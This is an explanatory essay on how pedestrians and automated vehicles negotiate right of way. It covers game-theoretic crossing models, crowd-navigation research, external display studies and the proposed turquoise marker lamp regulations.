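A driver who cuts into an automated vehicle's safe gap is counting on the vehicle to brake. People routinely bargain over road space this way, mostly with each other, and traffic law only partly settles who gets the space.

### What right of way leaves open

Right-of-way rules often determine who must give way only after someone has made a move, such as stepping off the kerb. When two drivers meet on a street where parked cars leave room for only one car, both may have an equal right to continue, but one still has to reverse. Even under the German zip-merging rule, drivers have to work out which car goes into which gap.

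Drivers and pedestrians show whether they intend to yield mainly through their speed and position. A driver who intends to stop slows down early, while one who doesn't keeps a steady speed. A pedestrian who wants to go first moves to the kerb and looks at the driver, while one who would rather wait steps back or looks at her phone. Eye contact or a wave usually settles any remaining doubt. When two drivers meet on a narrow street, the one nearer to a gap in the parked cars tends to pull in, unless there is already a queue behind him.

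In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2016) observes that on most streets pedestrians always yield to cars, even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose in a collision, and the driver might be drunk or not paying attention.

### The crossing game

Millard-Ball compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A version with invented payoffs shows why an automated vehicle changes the outcome. A pedestrian gains 1 by crossing first, gets 0 by waiting, and loses C if the vehicle hits her. If q is the chance that the vehicle will not yield, crossing is worth

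(1 − q) × 1 − q × C

This is above zero only if q is less than 1/(1 + C). With C = 1,000, she should cross only if q is below about 0.1%.

Suppose one driver in 200 would fail to stop, so q is 0.5%. The pedestrian waits even if she has right of way, because right of way affects her decision only if it makes drivers more likely to stop. If she knows that the vehicle always yields, q is zero and she crosses however large C is. The vehicle then has to wait for her and for the next pedestrian who knows it will yield.

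Human drivers can play this game too. A collision usually harms a driver less than a pedestrian, so C is smaller. If C is 50, a driver will cut in whenever q is below about 2%, so drivers need much less assurance than pedestrians do. Millard-Ball adds that automated vehicles might cut in front of each other for the same reason, unless their makers program them to cooperate.

The pedestrian's advantage depends on the vehicle having room to stop, which Millard-Ball assumes. Stepping out right in front of it is as dangerous as ever. The pedestrian also has to know that nobody is driving. If she can't tell, q, the chance that a vehicle won't stop, is an average over all the traffic. If human drivers fail to stop 0.5% of the time and automated vehicles always stop, that average drops below 0.1% only when more than 80% of vehicles are automated. This uncertainty discourages people from stepping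 out, but it doesn't protect robotaxis that pedestrians can recognise.

Millard-Ball imagines a city in 2050 where people cross at will, children play basketball on residential streets and Manhattan is gridlocked. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could respond by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and punishing jaywalkers. Or they could turn busy streets over to pedestrians and move drop-off points to the edges of the district.

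Some of what he predicts would be an improvement. A pedestrian who makes a vehicle stop at a crosswalk is only using the right of way she already has under the traffic code. She exploits the vehicle when she takes someone else's right of way, for example by walking out against a red signal because she knows the vehicle will brake.

Millard-Ball's prediction came from a model. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports that he had not yet tried stepping in front of an automated vehicle, because he always saw them "a bit too late". Ten years later, Waymo's vehicles complete half a million paid rides a week, so pedestrians evidently don't bring them to a standstill. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because it concerns streets where automated vehicles dominate, and human drivers still far outnumber Waymo's vehicles. Google's early test cars had already had a mild form of the problem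 at stop signs that other drivers rolled through.

### Sequential chicken

In the crossing game, each side makes a single decision, but a driver and a pedestrian can adjust to each other several times as they approach. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled such an encounter at a crossing or junction without signs and called the model sequential chicken.

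*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths cross. The paths are divided into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move forward one box (slow) or two (fast). If they reach the boxes around the crossing point together, they collide. The model measures every outcome in seconds, so the penalty for a collision is the amount of time a player would give up to avoid it.

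The value of any position depends on the four positions that could follow it, one for each combination of the two players' choices of slow or fast. The software therefore starts at the crossing point and works backwards. At each step it searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

A simplified version of the game, again with invented numbers, works as follows. If only one player yields, that player loses one second and the other loses nothing. If both do the same thing, they are still on course to collide, and they play again one turn closer. If they both do the same thing on the last turn, they collide and lose 100 seconds each.

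Let L be the loss, in seconds, that each player expects if the tie continues. In equilibrium, each player yields with probability (L − 1)/(2L − 1) and expects to lose L²/(2L − 1) seconds. On the last turn, L is 100, so each yields with probability 49.7% and expects to lose about 50 seconds. That loss becomes L for the turn before, and the calculation repeats back to the first turn.

| Turns left | Chance that each player yields |
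|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 1 | 50% |

The chance of yielding never goes far above one half because yielding here means slowing down without stopping, and two players who both slow down still arrive together. They do best by being unpredictable, since this gives them a chance of choosing differently. About 84% of encounters are settled within five turns, but one in 200 ends in a collision.

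Valuing a collision at 100 seconds is unrealistically low. At a million seconds, and with enough turns for the players to reach an outcome, the probability falls to about one in two million. It can't fall to zero, because the other player would then have no reason to yield. Soni and Fox call this small probability a credible threat, and recommend the model for controlling vehicles as well as for describing pedestrians.

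A one-in-two-million chance of a collision matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. If each of Waymo's weekly rides involved one contested encounter of this kind, its vehicles would hit somebody about every four weeks because of a policy its engineers had chosen. Counting its share of the collisions, the vehicle's side would still lose about one second per encounter on average, the same as if it always gave way. Its passengers would save half a second on average, but the pedestrians would suffer the injuries.

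Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might make people yield by coming uncomfortably close to them, which is a smaller penalty than a collision but would be applied more often. Such a vehicle would injure fewer people but frighten more. It would also put more pressure on frail or nervous people than on confident teenagers, and would have no effect on anyone who hadn't noticed it.

The model treats the two players as equally vulnerable. In an extension that Soni and Fox describe, the pedestrian is more vulnerable than the car. The car becomes less likely to yield, while the pedestrian's chance of yielding stays the same, so the car wins more often. This may well describe present-day traffic, but it is a poor reason to program a vehicle to behave that way, since most people think whoever creates the danger should take more care.

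### Twenty-seven people and a very slow vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model with a real one-person automated vehicle, which they limited to 0.2 m/s. They asked each of 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times. The volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal walking speed. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

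The vehicle followed the sequential chicken model, with a collision penalty of 100 seconds. Soni and Fox recorded 5,773 data points, 572 of them while the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to meet. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. As the distance shrank from four metres to one, pedestrians became more likely to yield, roughly as the model predicts.

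The volunteers' behaviour best fitted a collision penalty of only three seconds. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic and offer several explanations for the difference. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, the volunteers knew that the passenger could stop it, and they may have been reacting to the discomfort of a near miss rather than to the risk of being hit. The passenger made three emergency stops. All three volunteers said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

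In the model, each player yields about half the time within the last metre, but apart from those three cases, almost all the volunteers who got that close gave way. People can stop, an option the model leaves out. The car could stop too, and should do so for safety.

The trial supports the idea that people bargain by adjusting their speed, and it shows how quickly some of them will act assertively once they know that a vehicle can't hurt them. It doesn't estimate how often strangers would do this on a street. To call this game correct, researchers would also need to show that other games fit the data less well. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review of the field, describes an alternative by Johora and Müller in which one side moves first and the pedestrian can also walk around the car.

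### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle can get stuck among people even when they are not trying to exploit it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains how it arises.

The robot predicts each nearby person's path separately. Each prediction becomes less certain further into the future, so the area that person might occupy grows. In a crowd, these areas soon overlap and cover every way forward, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or makes a wild detour.

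Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, so better prediction isn't enough to solve the problem. When several people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, and the robot has to go all the way round them. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot steered so far out of people's way that it hit a wall, while the people in the room passed between one another without trouble.

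They managed it because each person makes a little room for the others. A robot that predicts each path separately can't take this into account, since it treats people's paths as fixed and itself as the only one who can move aside. Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The software considers a whole set of paths at once, and multiplies its probability by a factor for each pair of people, or person and robot, at each moment:

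1 − α × exp(−distance / 2h²)

Here α is the strength of the effect and h sets how much space people keep. If α is 0.99 and h is 0.5, with distances in metres, the factor is 0.98 for a pair two metres apart and 0.34 for a pair 20 cm apart. Sets of paths in which people nearly touch become improbable, and those in which everyone shifts slightly become likely. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable set.

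Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this over about three months in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel six metres between a buffet and a pizza counter. Customers had barely noticed an earlier version, so the team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. In 488 completed runs, the full cooperative method did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A planner that only reacted to obstacles failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

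An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which Trautman and colleagues think probably influenced the crowd. But the people in the crowd were ordinary customers getting lunch, and they made room for the robot.

It is less clear whether the method suits a road vehicle. Predicting that people will step aside helps the robot only if they do. A cafeteria robot that gets this wrong bumps someone's shin, but a two-tonne car has to be able to stop. The car can do that at walking pace in a crowded car park. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian's safety depends on her hurrying up as predicted.

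### When both sides wait

Courtesy can cause a standstill too. A pedestrian stops at the kerb to see what the vehicle will do, the vehicle stops in case she crosses, and neither moves. Two people would resolve this with a wave. In *Cooperative Decision-Making in Shared Spaces*, Varga, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose that the vehicle use her posture, gestures and gaze to estimate how strongly she intends to cross, on a scale from 0 to 1. While she stands near the road, the software multiplies the minimum distance the vehicle must keep from her by this number. If she seems uninterested in crossing, the distance shrinks and the vehicle drives on carefully.

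This ends the standstill, but it makes her safety margin depend on a guess about whether she intends to cross. If the normal minimum is two metres and the estimate is 0.3, the vehicle may pass 60 cm away. In the simulations by Varga and colleagues, pedestrians who intended to cross had values between 0.5 and 1, so the vehicle could pass at half the normal minimum distance from somebody about to step out. It would be safer to keep the minimum distance fixed and use the estimate only to decide when the vehicle moves off.

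Varga and colleagues compared their planner with one that followed simple rules about current distance and speed. Over 100 simulated encounters, the rule-based planner scored −16.5 on average and theirs scored −1.2, where higher is better. The rules ignored what would happen next, so it isn't surprising that looking ahead helped. But the score was the smallest time-to-collision minus the total time and the hardest acceleration, all weighted equally, so a second of delay counted as much as a second of safety margin. The pedestrians were also simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

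### Does a norm solve the crossing game?

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) thinks that this reasoning starts from the wrong premise. A society prospers when its members cooperate, and cooperation requires trust, which he defines as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. Agents who only maximise their own reward exploit that vulnerability and destroy the trust. Social norms, which include morality, law and conventions such as driving on the right, exist to prevent this. Kuipers argues that robots must follow these norms to earn a place in society.

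Kuipers argues that an automated vehicle earns trust in ordinary driving by obeying traffic law, signaling what it is about to do, taking turns and deferring to others when appropriate. It also slows when a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be running after it. He expects trust to spread quickly because vehicles with the same software behave alike, so how one vehicle behaves is evidence of how the others will.

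He illustrates exploitation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so a norm of loyalty needs support from outside the game. In the crossing game, by contrast, a pedestrian does best to wait if she expects the driver to go, and the driver does best to stop if he expects her to go. A norm such as "whoever gets there first goes first" is therefore self-enforcing between people, because anyone who jumps the queue risks a crash.

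An always-yielding vehicle removes that risk for the pedestrian, so she can safely ignore the norm while the vehicle continues to follow it. The behaviour that makes the vehicle trustworthy also makes it easy to exploit. Because the vehicles share software, people can learn from one what to expect from the others, and knowledge of how to exploit them spreads as fast as trust in them. Kuipers's norms restrain the robot, but they restrain the pedestrian only if she cares about them or if somebody might fine or scold her.

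Many people do care about others. Kuipers notes that people playing simple economic games often trust others not to exploit them, and are often right. A fairly small share of considerate pedestrians would keep traffic moving. If each person who reaches a crossing lets the vehicle go with probability g, an average of (1 − g)/g people cross before it can move. That is nine people when one in ten is considerate, which takes 36 seconds at four seconds each, and one person when half are. So a norm could make the delay tolerable on most streets, even though it wouldn't make selfish people stop. But outside a railway station at rush hour, with people arriving all the time, nobody may notice that a vehicle is waiting.

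A norm is even less effective against someone who blocks a vehicle deliberately. In the crossing game, the pedestrian wants to reach the other side. A person who wants to annoy the operator or frighten the passenger gains from the stop itself and has no reason to leave the road. He would hesitate to do this to a human driver, who might do something rash. If a vehicle never advances on a person, he can hold it there as long as he likes, which could put a passenger alone at night in danger.

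If someone blocks an automated vehicle to harass its occupants, it is better for the vehicle to back away and take another route where it can, and for the operator to call the police, than for the vehicle to act more threateningly. A more threatening vehicle would need software that could distinguish a harasser from a person who has collapsed or is confused. Legislators could make obstructing an occupied vehicle an offence, and the vehicle's cameras would supply the evidence, although they would also record everyone else on the street.

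### Who should adapt?

Philosophers who write about mixed traffic, in which automated vehicles and human drivers share the road, have asked which of the two should change. One answer is that automated vehicles should drive more like people, because other road users base their expectations on long experience with human drivers, and a vehicle that brakes where nobody else would may get hit from behind.

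Human driving mixes useful conventions with bad habits. Slowing early to show that one is going to stop takes an extra second and helps everyone. Rolling through stop signs and cutting in too closely are also common, and a fleet that copied these habits would be easier to predict but more dangerous. Designers can copy only the useful conventions, but if a vehicle is trained on human driving, they first have to separate those conventions from the bad habits.

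The opposite approach is to make human driving more like automated driving, for example with devices that prevent speeding or stop a drunk person from starting the car. Drivers may object that this restricts their freedom, but the objection is weaker because speeding and drunk driving also endanger other people. If every car kept to the speed limit, an automated vehicle that did so would no longer stand out, and drivers would no longer be tempted to overtake it.

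Pedestrians have the best case for not having to adapt to driverless vehicles, because they endanger others least and never agreed to share the street with them. Yet fences and tougher jaywalking laws would make pedestrians adapt the most, by making them walk further and wait longer so that other people's vehicles could keep moving. Separation makes sense on freeways, and pedestrian-only streets would achieve it by keeping vehicles out. On a residential street with no crossing, pedestrians and vehicles will still have to take turns.

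Differences in local customs are another argument for changing the vehicles. Drivers in one town may stop for anyone near the kerb, while drivers in another stop for nobody. A Scientific American article about Millard-Ball's work predicts that such customs will become irrelevant once every vehicle yields. That would help visitors, who don't know the custom, but a company's software would also replace arrangements that residents had worked out for themselves.

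### How assertive should a vehicle be?

Operators have good reasons to want more assertive vehicles. A vehicle that hesitates at every junction delays its passengers, and drivers behind it may take risks to get past. Hesitation also confuses pedestrians, who can't tell whether the vehicle is waiting for them. The opposing worry is that vehicles described as assertive will in practice intimidate vulnerable road users.

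Both sides have a point, because the word covers different kinds of behaviour. A vehicle can make itself easier to predict by moving off promptly when its turn comes, or by keeping a steady speed when it has priority and nobody has stepped out. It can also drive towards a person in the road to make her move, which works only by frightening her.

A bluff lies between these. The vehicle approaches as if it were not going to stop, but its planner keeps enough distance to brake. This might persuade many pedestrians to wait, and it need not injure anyone. But pedestrians will find out that the vehicle always stops, and the bluff will then fail for the whole fleet at once. To restore it, the company would have to let some vehicles come closer or brake later than is safe.

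Regulators can set a limit before that point. A vehicle could take the right of way when the law gives it, but would have to brake for anyone in its path, even someone who should not be there, and could not use its approach to scare people. Engineers could test this by checking whether the vehicle can still stop at every moment of an encounter. The rule would leave pedestrians most of their advantage in the crossing game but cause some delay.

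Assertive driving also depends on the vehicle recognising whose turn it is. In California, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass highway patrol officers who had claimed the road in the usual way, by where they put their cars. A more assertive vehicle would have made that mistake worse.

At crossings where the delay becomes too long, a city can install a traffic signal. Pedestrians and vehicles then have fixed turns, so a vehicle no longer has to look dangerous to get pedestrians to yield. Some people will still cross on red in front of a vehicle they know will brake. The city can fine them, or lengthen the pedestrian green phase if so many cross on red that it seems too short.

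## Telling people what the vehicle will do

Where there is no traffic signal, a pedestrian has to judge from the vehicle itself whether it will stop. She can partly tell from implicit signals, which are movements that let people infer what the vehicle will do, such as early braking, stopping well short of a crossing or edging forward. Designers can also add an external display, which researchers call an external human–machine interface (eHMI). It uses light, text, symbols or sound to tell people outside what the vehicle is doing or will do.

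Whether a vehicle signals implicitly or with a display, its planner has to decide to stop, the vehicle has to show that decision, and the pedestrian has to read the signal correctly and act in time. The two kinds of signal tend to fail at different steps.

### Reading the brakes

Braking is hard to fake, since a car that has slowed down really is easier to stop, but it takes time to become visible. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had a virtual car approach pedestrians at 48 km/h in a simulator. On some runs it began to brake 43 m away, just hard enough to stop 3 m short of them. After one second, a car braking this way is 31 m away and still travelling at about 40 km/h. A pedestrian who sees it almost from the front can easily miss a drop of 8 km/h. Engineers can make it clearer that the vehicle is stopping by having it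 brake harder at first than it needs to, though this is somewhat less comfortable for passengers.

A pedestrian who notices the braking may still misread the reason for it. The vehicle might be slowing for a turn, or for somebody further along, and then speed up as she steps out. The survey *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) cites an analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections involving pedestrians and cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them too. A young child may not be able to judge a car's speed at all, and a blind pedestrian has to judge it by sound, which is difficult with a quiet electric vehicle.

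Inventing new movements doesn't help much. In one experiment covered by the survey, 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people expect it to stop, but the effect was small. Many viewers thought the car was avoiding the pedestrian or that something had gone wrong. Edging forward is ambiguous too, because pedestrians may take it for a driver's mistake.

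### Does anyone miss the driver?

When nobody is in the driver's seat, pedestrians get no glance, nod or wave. To test whether pedestrians need these signals, researchers have hidden a driver in a costume that looks like a car seat, so the car appears empty. De Winter and Dodou report that a 2019 study by Moore and colleagues showed that pedestrians usually cross without noticing an automated vehicle's features, and hardly change how they walk even when the driver's seat is empty.

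This suggests that most crossings don't depend on seeing the driver, whose eyes are often hidden by glare, sunglasses or darkness. The evidence is weaker for pedestrians who look for the driver's face because they are unsure. Observers in a car park recorded pedestrians looking at the driver in 65% of encounters. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, eye contact made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and people didn't want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, wherever its driver was looking.

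An automated vehicle is therefore at a disadvantage mainly in the last few metres, when it is moving slowly and the pedestrian doubts whether it will stop. This is also where a cautious vehicle and a cautious pedestrian get stuck waiting for each other.

### A signal before the brakes

A display can give information that a driver's face can't. The ADS plans a stop before it applies the brakes, so a display can show the plan before the vehicle slows. De Winter and Dodou call the potential gain "superhuman performance".

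Their main evidence is a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues, in which participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Cars that stopped for them began braking 35 m away. The display was a front brake light, a smile, the word "WALK" or a moving strip of lights, and it changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 m away. Participants felt safe sooner with each display than without one, and the gain was largest when the display changed at 50 m. When they ranked the four displays and a car without one, 23 of the 28 participants put the car without a display last.

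However, the car travels 15 metres between the display changing and the brakes being applied, and over that distance the pedestrian has nothing to check the signal against. She therefore has to trust the display when it saves the most time.

In real traffic, many people don't see the display. Cefkin and colleagues tested a light strip in a busy urban area and found that pedestrians often didn't notice it, although most said they liked the idea. In a road test by Shutko and colleagues, people looked at the vehicle no more often when it had a display. Of 30 pedestrians who met an automated shuttle with a display in mixed traffic, 17 called such communication necessary, 8 helpful and 5 unnecessary. Only 16 thought the display had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

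Some newer trials have also taken place outdoors. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) lists field experiments from 2023 and 2025. The 2025 experiment compared text, symbols and lights on vehicles that did not always yield. A Korean national project that ran from 2021 to 2026 included road demonstrations. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the results, projected messages cut pedestrians' decision time by 3.64 seconds, everyone decided to cross when the message indicated that the vehicle was yielding, and trust in automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%.

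Saving over three seconds would end many standstills. But the 100% figure is also a concern, because a message that everyone follows is safe only if it is never wrong.

### Eighteen correct signals, then a wrong one

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested what happens when a display is wrong. Sixty people each met 50 virtual cars in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. A white band of light around the car pulsed to signal that the car would yield. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others, one second after. Some cars yielded without using the light, and others drove on.

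Over the first 36 encounters, each person saw the light 18 times, and the car yielded every time. In the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car continued at 48 km/h and would reach the pedestrian in less than three seconds.

Thirty-five percent of the participants walked onto the road, and the virtual car ran into some of them. They had started walking as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing down. The rest seem to have waited for the car's movement to confirm the signal. These results exclude seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding.

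Participants then rated their trust in the car at around 2 out of 10. Their trust largely recovered as soon as the light worked again, although participants waited a little longer before stepping out. When the light failed a second time, after 12 more encounters, some participants who were used to the late light were on the road as the car passed, but nobody used to the early light was. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more misuse. They speculate that the early light, unlike the late one, had given people time to learn to wait for the car to brake.

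Eighteen correct signals were not enough to justify stepping out. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the odds after a run of successes, puts the chance of failure after n successes in a row at 1 in (n + 2). After 18 successes, that is 1 in 20. The pedestrian in the crossing game needed the chance that the vehicle wouldn't stop to be below about 1 in 1,000, so she would have to see roughly a thousand correct signals first. Few people will count, and almost everyone would learn to stop checking if a fleet's lights worked 999 times in 1,000.

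The experiment doesn't show that a third of pedestrians would do this on a real street. A virtual car can't hurt anyone, and the consent form had explained what the light meant. The researchers had also made the light brighter because people sometimes overlooked an earlier design in pilot tests. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, also told its participants beforehand that a strip of lights would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, and told the pedestrians that one of the vehicles would stop for them. Such studies measure how people use a display after someone has explained it, whereas on the street many would miss it or have to guess what it meant.

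### Who is the light for?

A display can mislead people even when it is working properly. Suppose a woman is waiting at the kerb, and an automated vehicle detects a man on a crosswalk 30 m beyond her. The vehicle turns on its light to signal that it will stop for him. The signal is accurate, but the woman thinks it is meant for her and steps in front of the vehicle, which hasn't planned to stop before it reaches her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe this as a realistic version of the failure in their study, and suggest teaching pedestrians that the light may be meant for someone else. That is sound advice, but it removes most of the light's value to anyone who isn't alone on the street.

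Designers have tried to make the signal more personal. In a virtual-reality test by Epke and colleagues, pedestrians gestured that they wanted to cross and the vehicle responded by displaying "I SEE YOU", which let them stop gesturing sooner. If two people are at the kerb, though, neither can tell which of them the message is for. Augmented-reality glasses could show each person a separate message, but then pedestrians would need equipment to cross the road safely.

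More vehicles make the problem worse. A pedestrian on a multi-lane street may watch the display on the nearest vehicle and miss a car approaching in the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) investigates this kind of interference using eye tracking in virtual reality. If several vehicles have displays, the pedestrian has to divide her attention among them.

No single format reaches everyone. A blind pedestrian can't see a light strip, and text doesn't help a child who can't read or a visitor who doesn't know the language. A small child might take a smile on the front of a car as an invitation. A spoken message reaches blind pedestrians, but, like a light, it also reaches people it isn't meant for.

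The vehicle's plan may also change after it signals. If it signals that it will yield and the pedestrian hesitates, the planner may decide to go, and she may step out just as the light goes off. A robot law could prevent this by treating the signal as a commitment. Once the light is on, the vehicle would have to stop and stay stopped until everyone near its path had crossed or moved away. This would cause some delay, and engineers could not use the light to announce plans that the vehicle might still drop.

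### "Stopping" and "walk"

Displays can show the vehicle's plan or tell the pedestrian what to do. ISO 23049:2018, an international guidance document, and the human-factors experts whom de Winter and Dodou cite advise against instructions such as "WALK". Another vehicle may be approaching, or the wrong pedestrian may follow the instruction.

De Winter and Dodou also present the case for instructions. They argue that an instruction is unambiguous, and that it is safe, just as a pedestrian traffic light is, if the vehicle can establish that it is safe to cross. In experiments, people understand "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly but have to learn what abstract lights mean. However, when a car displays "GO", some people can't tell whether it means that they should go or that the car will.

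Unlike a traffic light, which shows red to crossing traffic when it shows green to a pedestrian, an automated vehicle has no control over the next lane. It can report its own plan with some authority, but "WALK" also implies that every other driver will let the pedestrian cross, including drivers the vehicle's sensors may not be able to see. It also implies that the pedestrian can get across in time, which may not be true of someone with a walking frame.

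Instructing a pedestrian to walk also takes over part of a decision that belongs to her. She may reasonably think that someone has already checked for other traffic. If the display shows only that the vehicle is stopping, she still has to look for other traffic and decide whether to cross.

De Winter and Dodou leave liability out of their survey, but moral responsibility is fairly clear in the simplest case, where the display shows that the vehicle is stopping and the vehicle then hits a pedestrian. The blame falls mainly on the company, which controls the planner, the brakes and the display. If the display shows an instruction to walk and a human driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian, that driver may be at fault, but the company shares the responsibility because it told the pedestrian to cross.

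A company can't avoid all of this by sticking to statements. The light in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment gave no instruction, but a third of the participants treated it as permission. A manufacturer that has read the study can foresee that some people will do so. Statements are still the better choice because they promise no more than the vehicle can deliver, but the company should design the display for people who will take it as permission.

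The case for displays is strongest when a vehicle is already slow or stationary, because a light can replace eye contact with a driver and pedestrians can check it against the vehicle's movement. Although displays save the most time in experiments when the vehicle is at full speed, the case for them is weakest there. Regulators have so far shown more interest in a simpler signal that doesn't indicate what the vehicle will do.

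### Turquoise marker lamps

A marker lamp shows only that an ADS is driving. SAE International first published guidelines for these lamps in 2019 and revised them in *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). The usual colour is turquoise, which other vehicle lights and traffic signals don't use.

The police may benefit most from a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. An officer who sees a man watching a film behind the wheel needs to know whether he or the car is driving. The lamp is less useful to a pedestrian, since it stays on whether or not the car will stop for her.

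Mercedes-Benz did the most to introduce the lamps on cars on sale, fitting them to work with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. Nevada allowed them on production cars and California only on development vehicles, according to Tweakers' *Mercedes-auto's krijgen in VS markeringslichten voor zelfrijdende functie*. In Germany, the regional authority in Stuttgart has permitted tests nationwide until July 2028, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami*. GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023) records that German and industry experts demonstrated the lamps to the United Nations working party on vehicle lighting in October 2023, by which time China had a draft standard that also used turquoise.

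The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed common rules for cyan lamps on automated vehicles in October 2026. Manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps, but those that did would have to follow the same specifications. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi*, a vehicle could have between four and eight lamps, which would shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be lit only while nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road, which rules out lane keeping and cruise control under a driver's supervision. The public has 30 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* reports that Mercedes-Benz supports the lamps as long as people learn what they mean. The company has since turned to a "Level 2++" system, according to UA.News'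 *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles*. That system couldn't use the lamps under the proposed rules because Level 2 systems require a driver to watch the road.

The restriction matters because some cars with only Level 2 driver support already have turquoise lamps. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith found such cars from more than one manufacturer in a Chinese shopping mall. He argues in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that nobody will be able to rely on the colour if any vehicle shows it without an engaged ADS. An officer who wonders whether the person asleep inside should be driving would get the answer "maybe no but also maybe yes". Smith had hardly seen such lamps on private cars on public roads, and he wants regulators to act before they become common.

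### Japan's proposal at the United Nations

In a proposal dated 16 October 2026, Japan asked for international rules for the marker lamps, with lamps at the front and rear of the vehicle and optional ones on the sides. The lamps would shine without flashing and change brightness only to dim at night. When a turn signal operates, the marker lamp on that side would go out. *Indoor Evaluation Experiment on the Nighttime Perception of Automated Driving System Marker*, by Abe, Kato and colleagues, describes earlier indoor tests by researchers at Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory. They tested how the lamps' brightness and lighting pattern affect people's ability to read turn signals at night.

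In support of the proposal, Japan cited survey results from Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. About 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a vehicle was driving in automated or manual mode, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan had presented a survey from the same four countries in April 2025, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) describes as a survey of drivers. If the 70% comes from that survey, it leaves out pedestrians who don't drive. It also measures what people want, which may not be what makes them safer. For example, a driver who hopes to cut in front of automated vehicles would have good reason to want to identify them.

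The working party on lighting considered a first draft of a regulation later that month. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan wanted to finish it without delay, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's road safety forum. The chair asked the drafting group to prepare an official document for the next session. Japan had wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, in time for the new UN regulation on approving automated driving systems, but they have missed that date.

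The objection to the colour may have some basis. De Winter and Dodou cite research in which people confused some shades of cyan with green. A pedestrian who makes that mistake could take a light that means "an ADS is driving" as a signal to go.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a September version of the draft would apply to vehicles fitted with the lamps and tentatively left countries free to prohibit their use. Earlier specifications, from June, would have made the lamps mandatory at the front and rear, and at the sides on some vehicles, according to the same source. They also banned manual switching, so that the lamps would light automatically and only in fully automated mode. That ban is worth keeping, because otherwise a driver could turn on the lamps to look at a phone without attracting police attention.

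### Does a marked vehicle invite abuse?

A lamp that identifies a vehicle as automated also shows people that it will reliably brake, and the crossing game predicts that they will take advantage of this. Dnews' *Πως ξεχωρίζεις τα αυτόνομα αυτοκίνητα;* reports that some unnamed experts fear drivers will behave more aggressively because they expect the software to react defensively.

The lamp would make the most difference on private cars. A robotaxi with a company logo and a lidar on its roof is already easy to spot, but a Mercedes in automated mode looks the same as one driven by a person. Unless the lamp shows that the car is driving itself, a driver thinking of cutting in has to allow for a distracted human at the wheel.

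A lamp showing that a vehicle is driving itself may also help other road users. A driver who sees it may leave more room because she expects early braking, and a pedestrian may stop trying to make eye contact with someone in the driver's seat who is watching a film. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts from France and Japan supported lamps visible from all sides in October 2025, for pedestrians as well as the police. It would be difficult to make the lamp visible only to the police, but regulators could instead give officers an electronic way to check a vehicle's mode.

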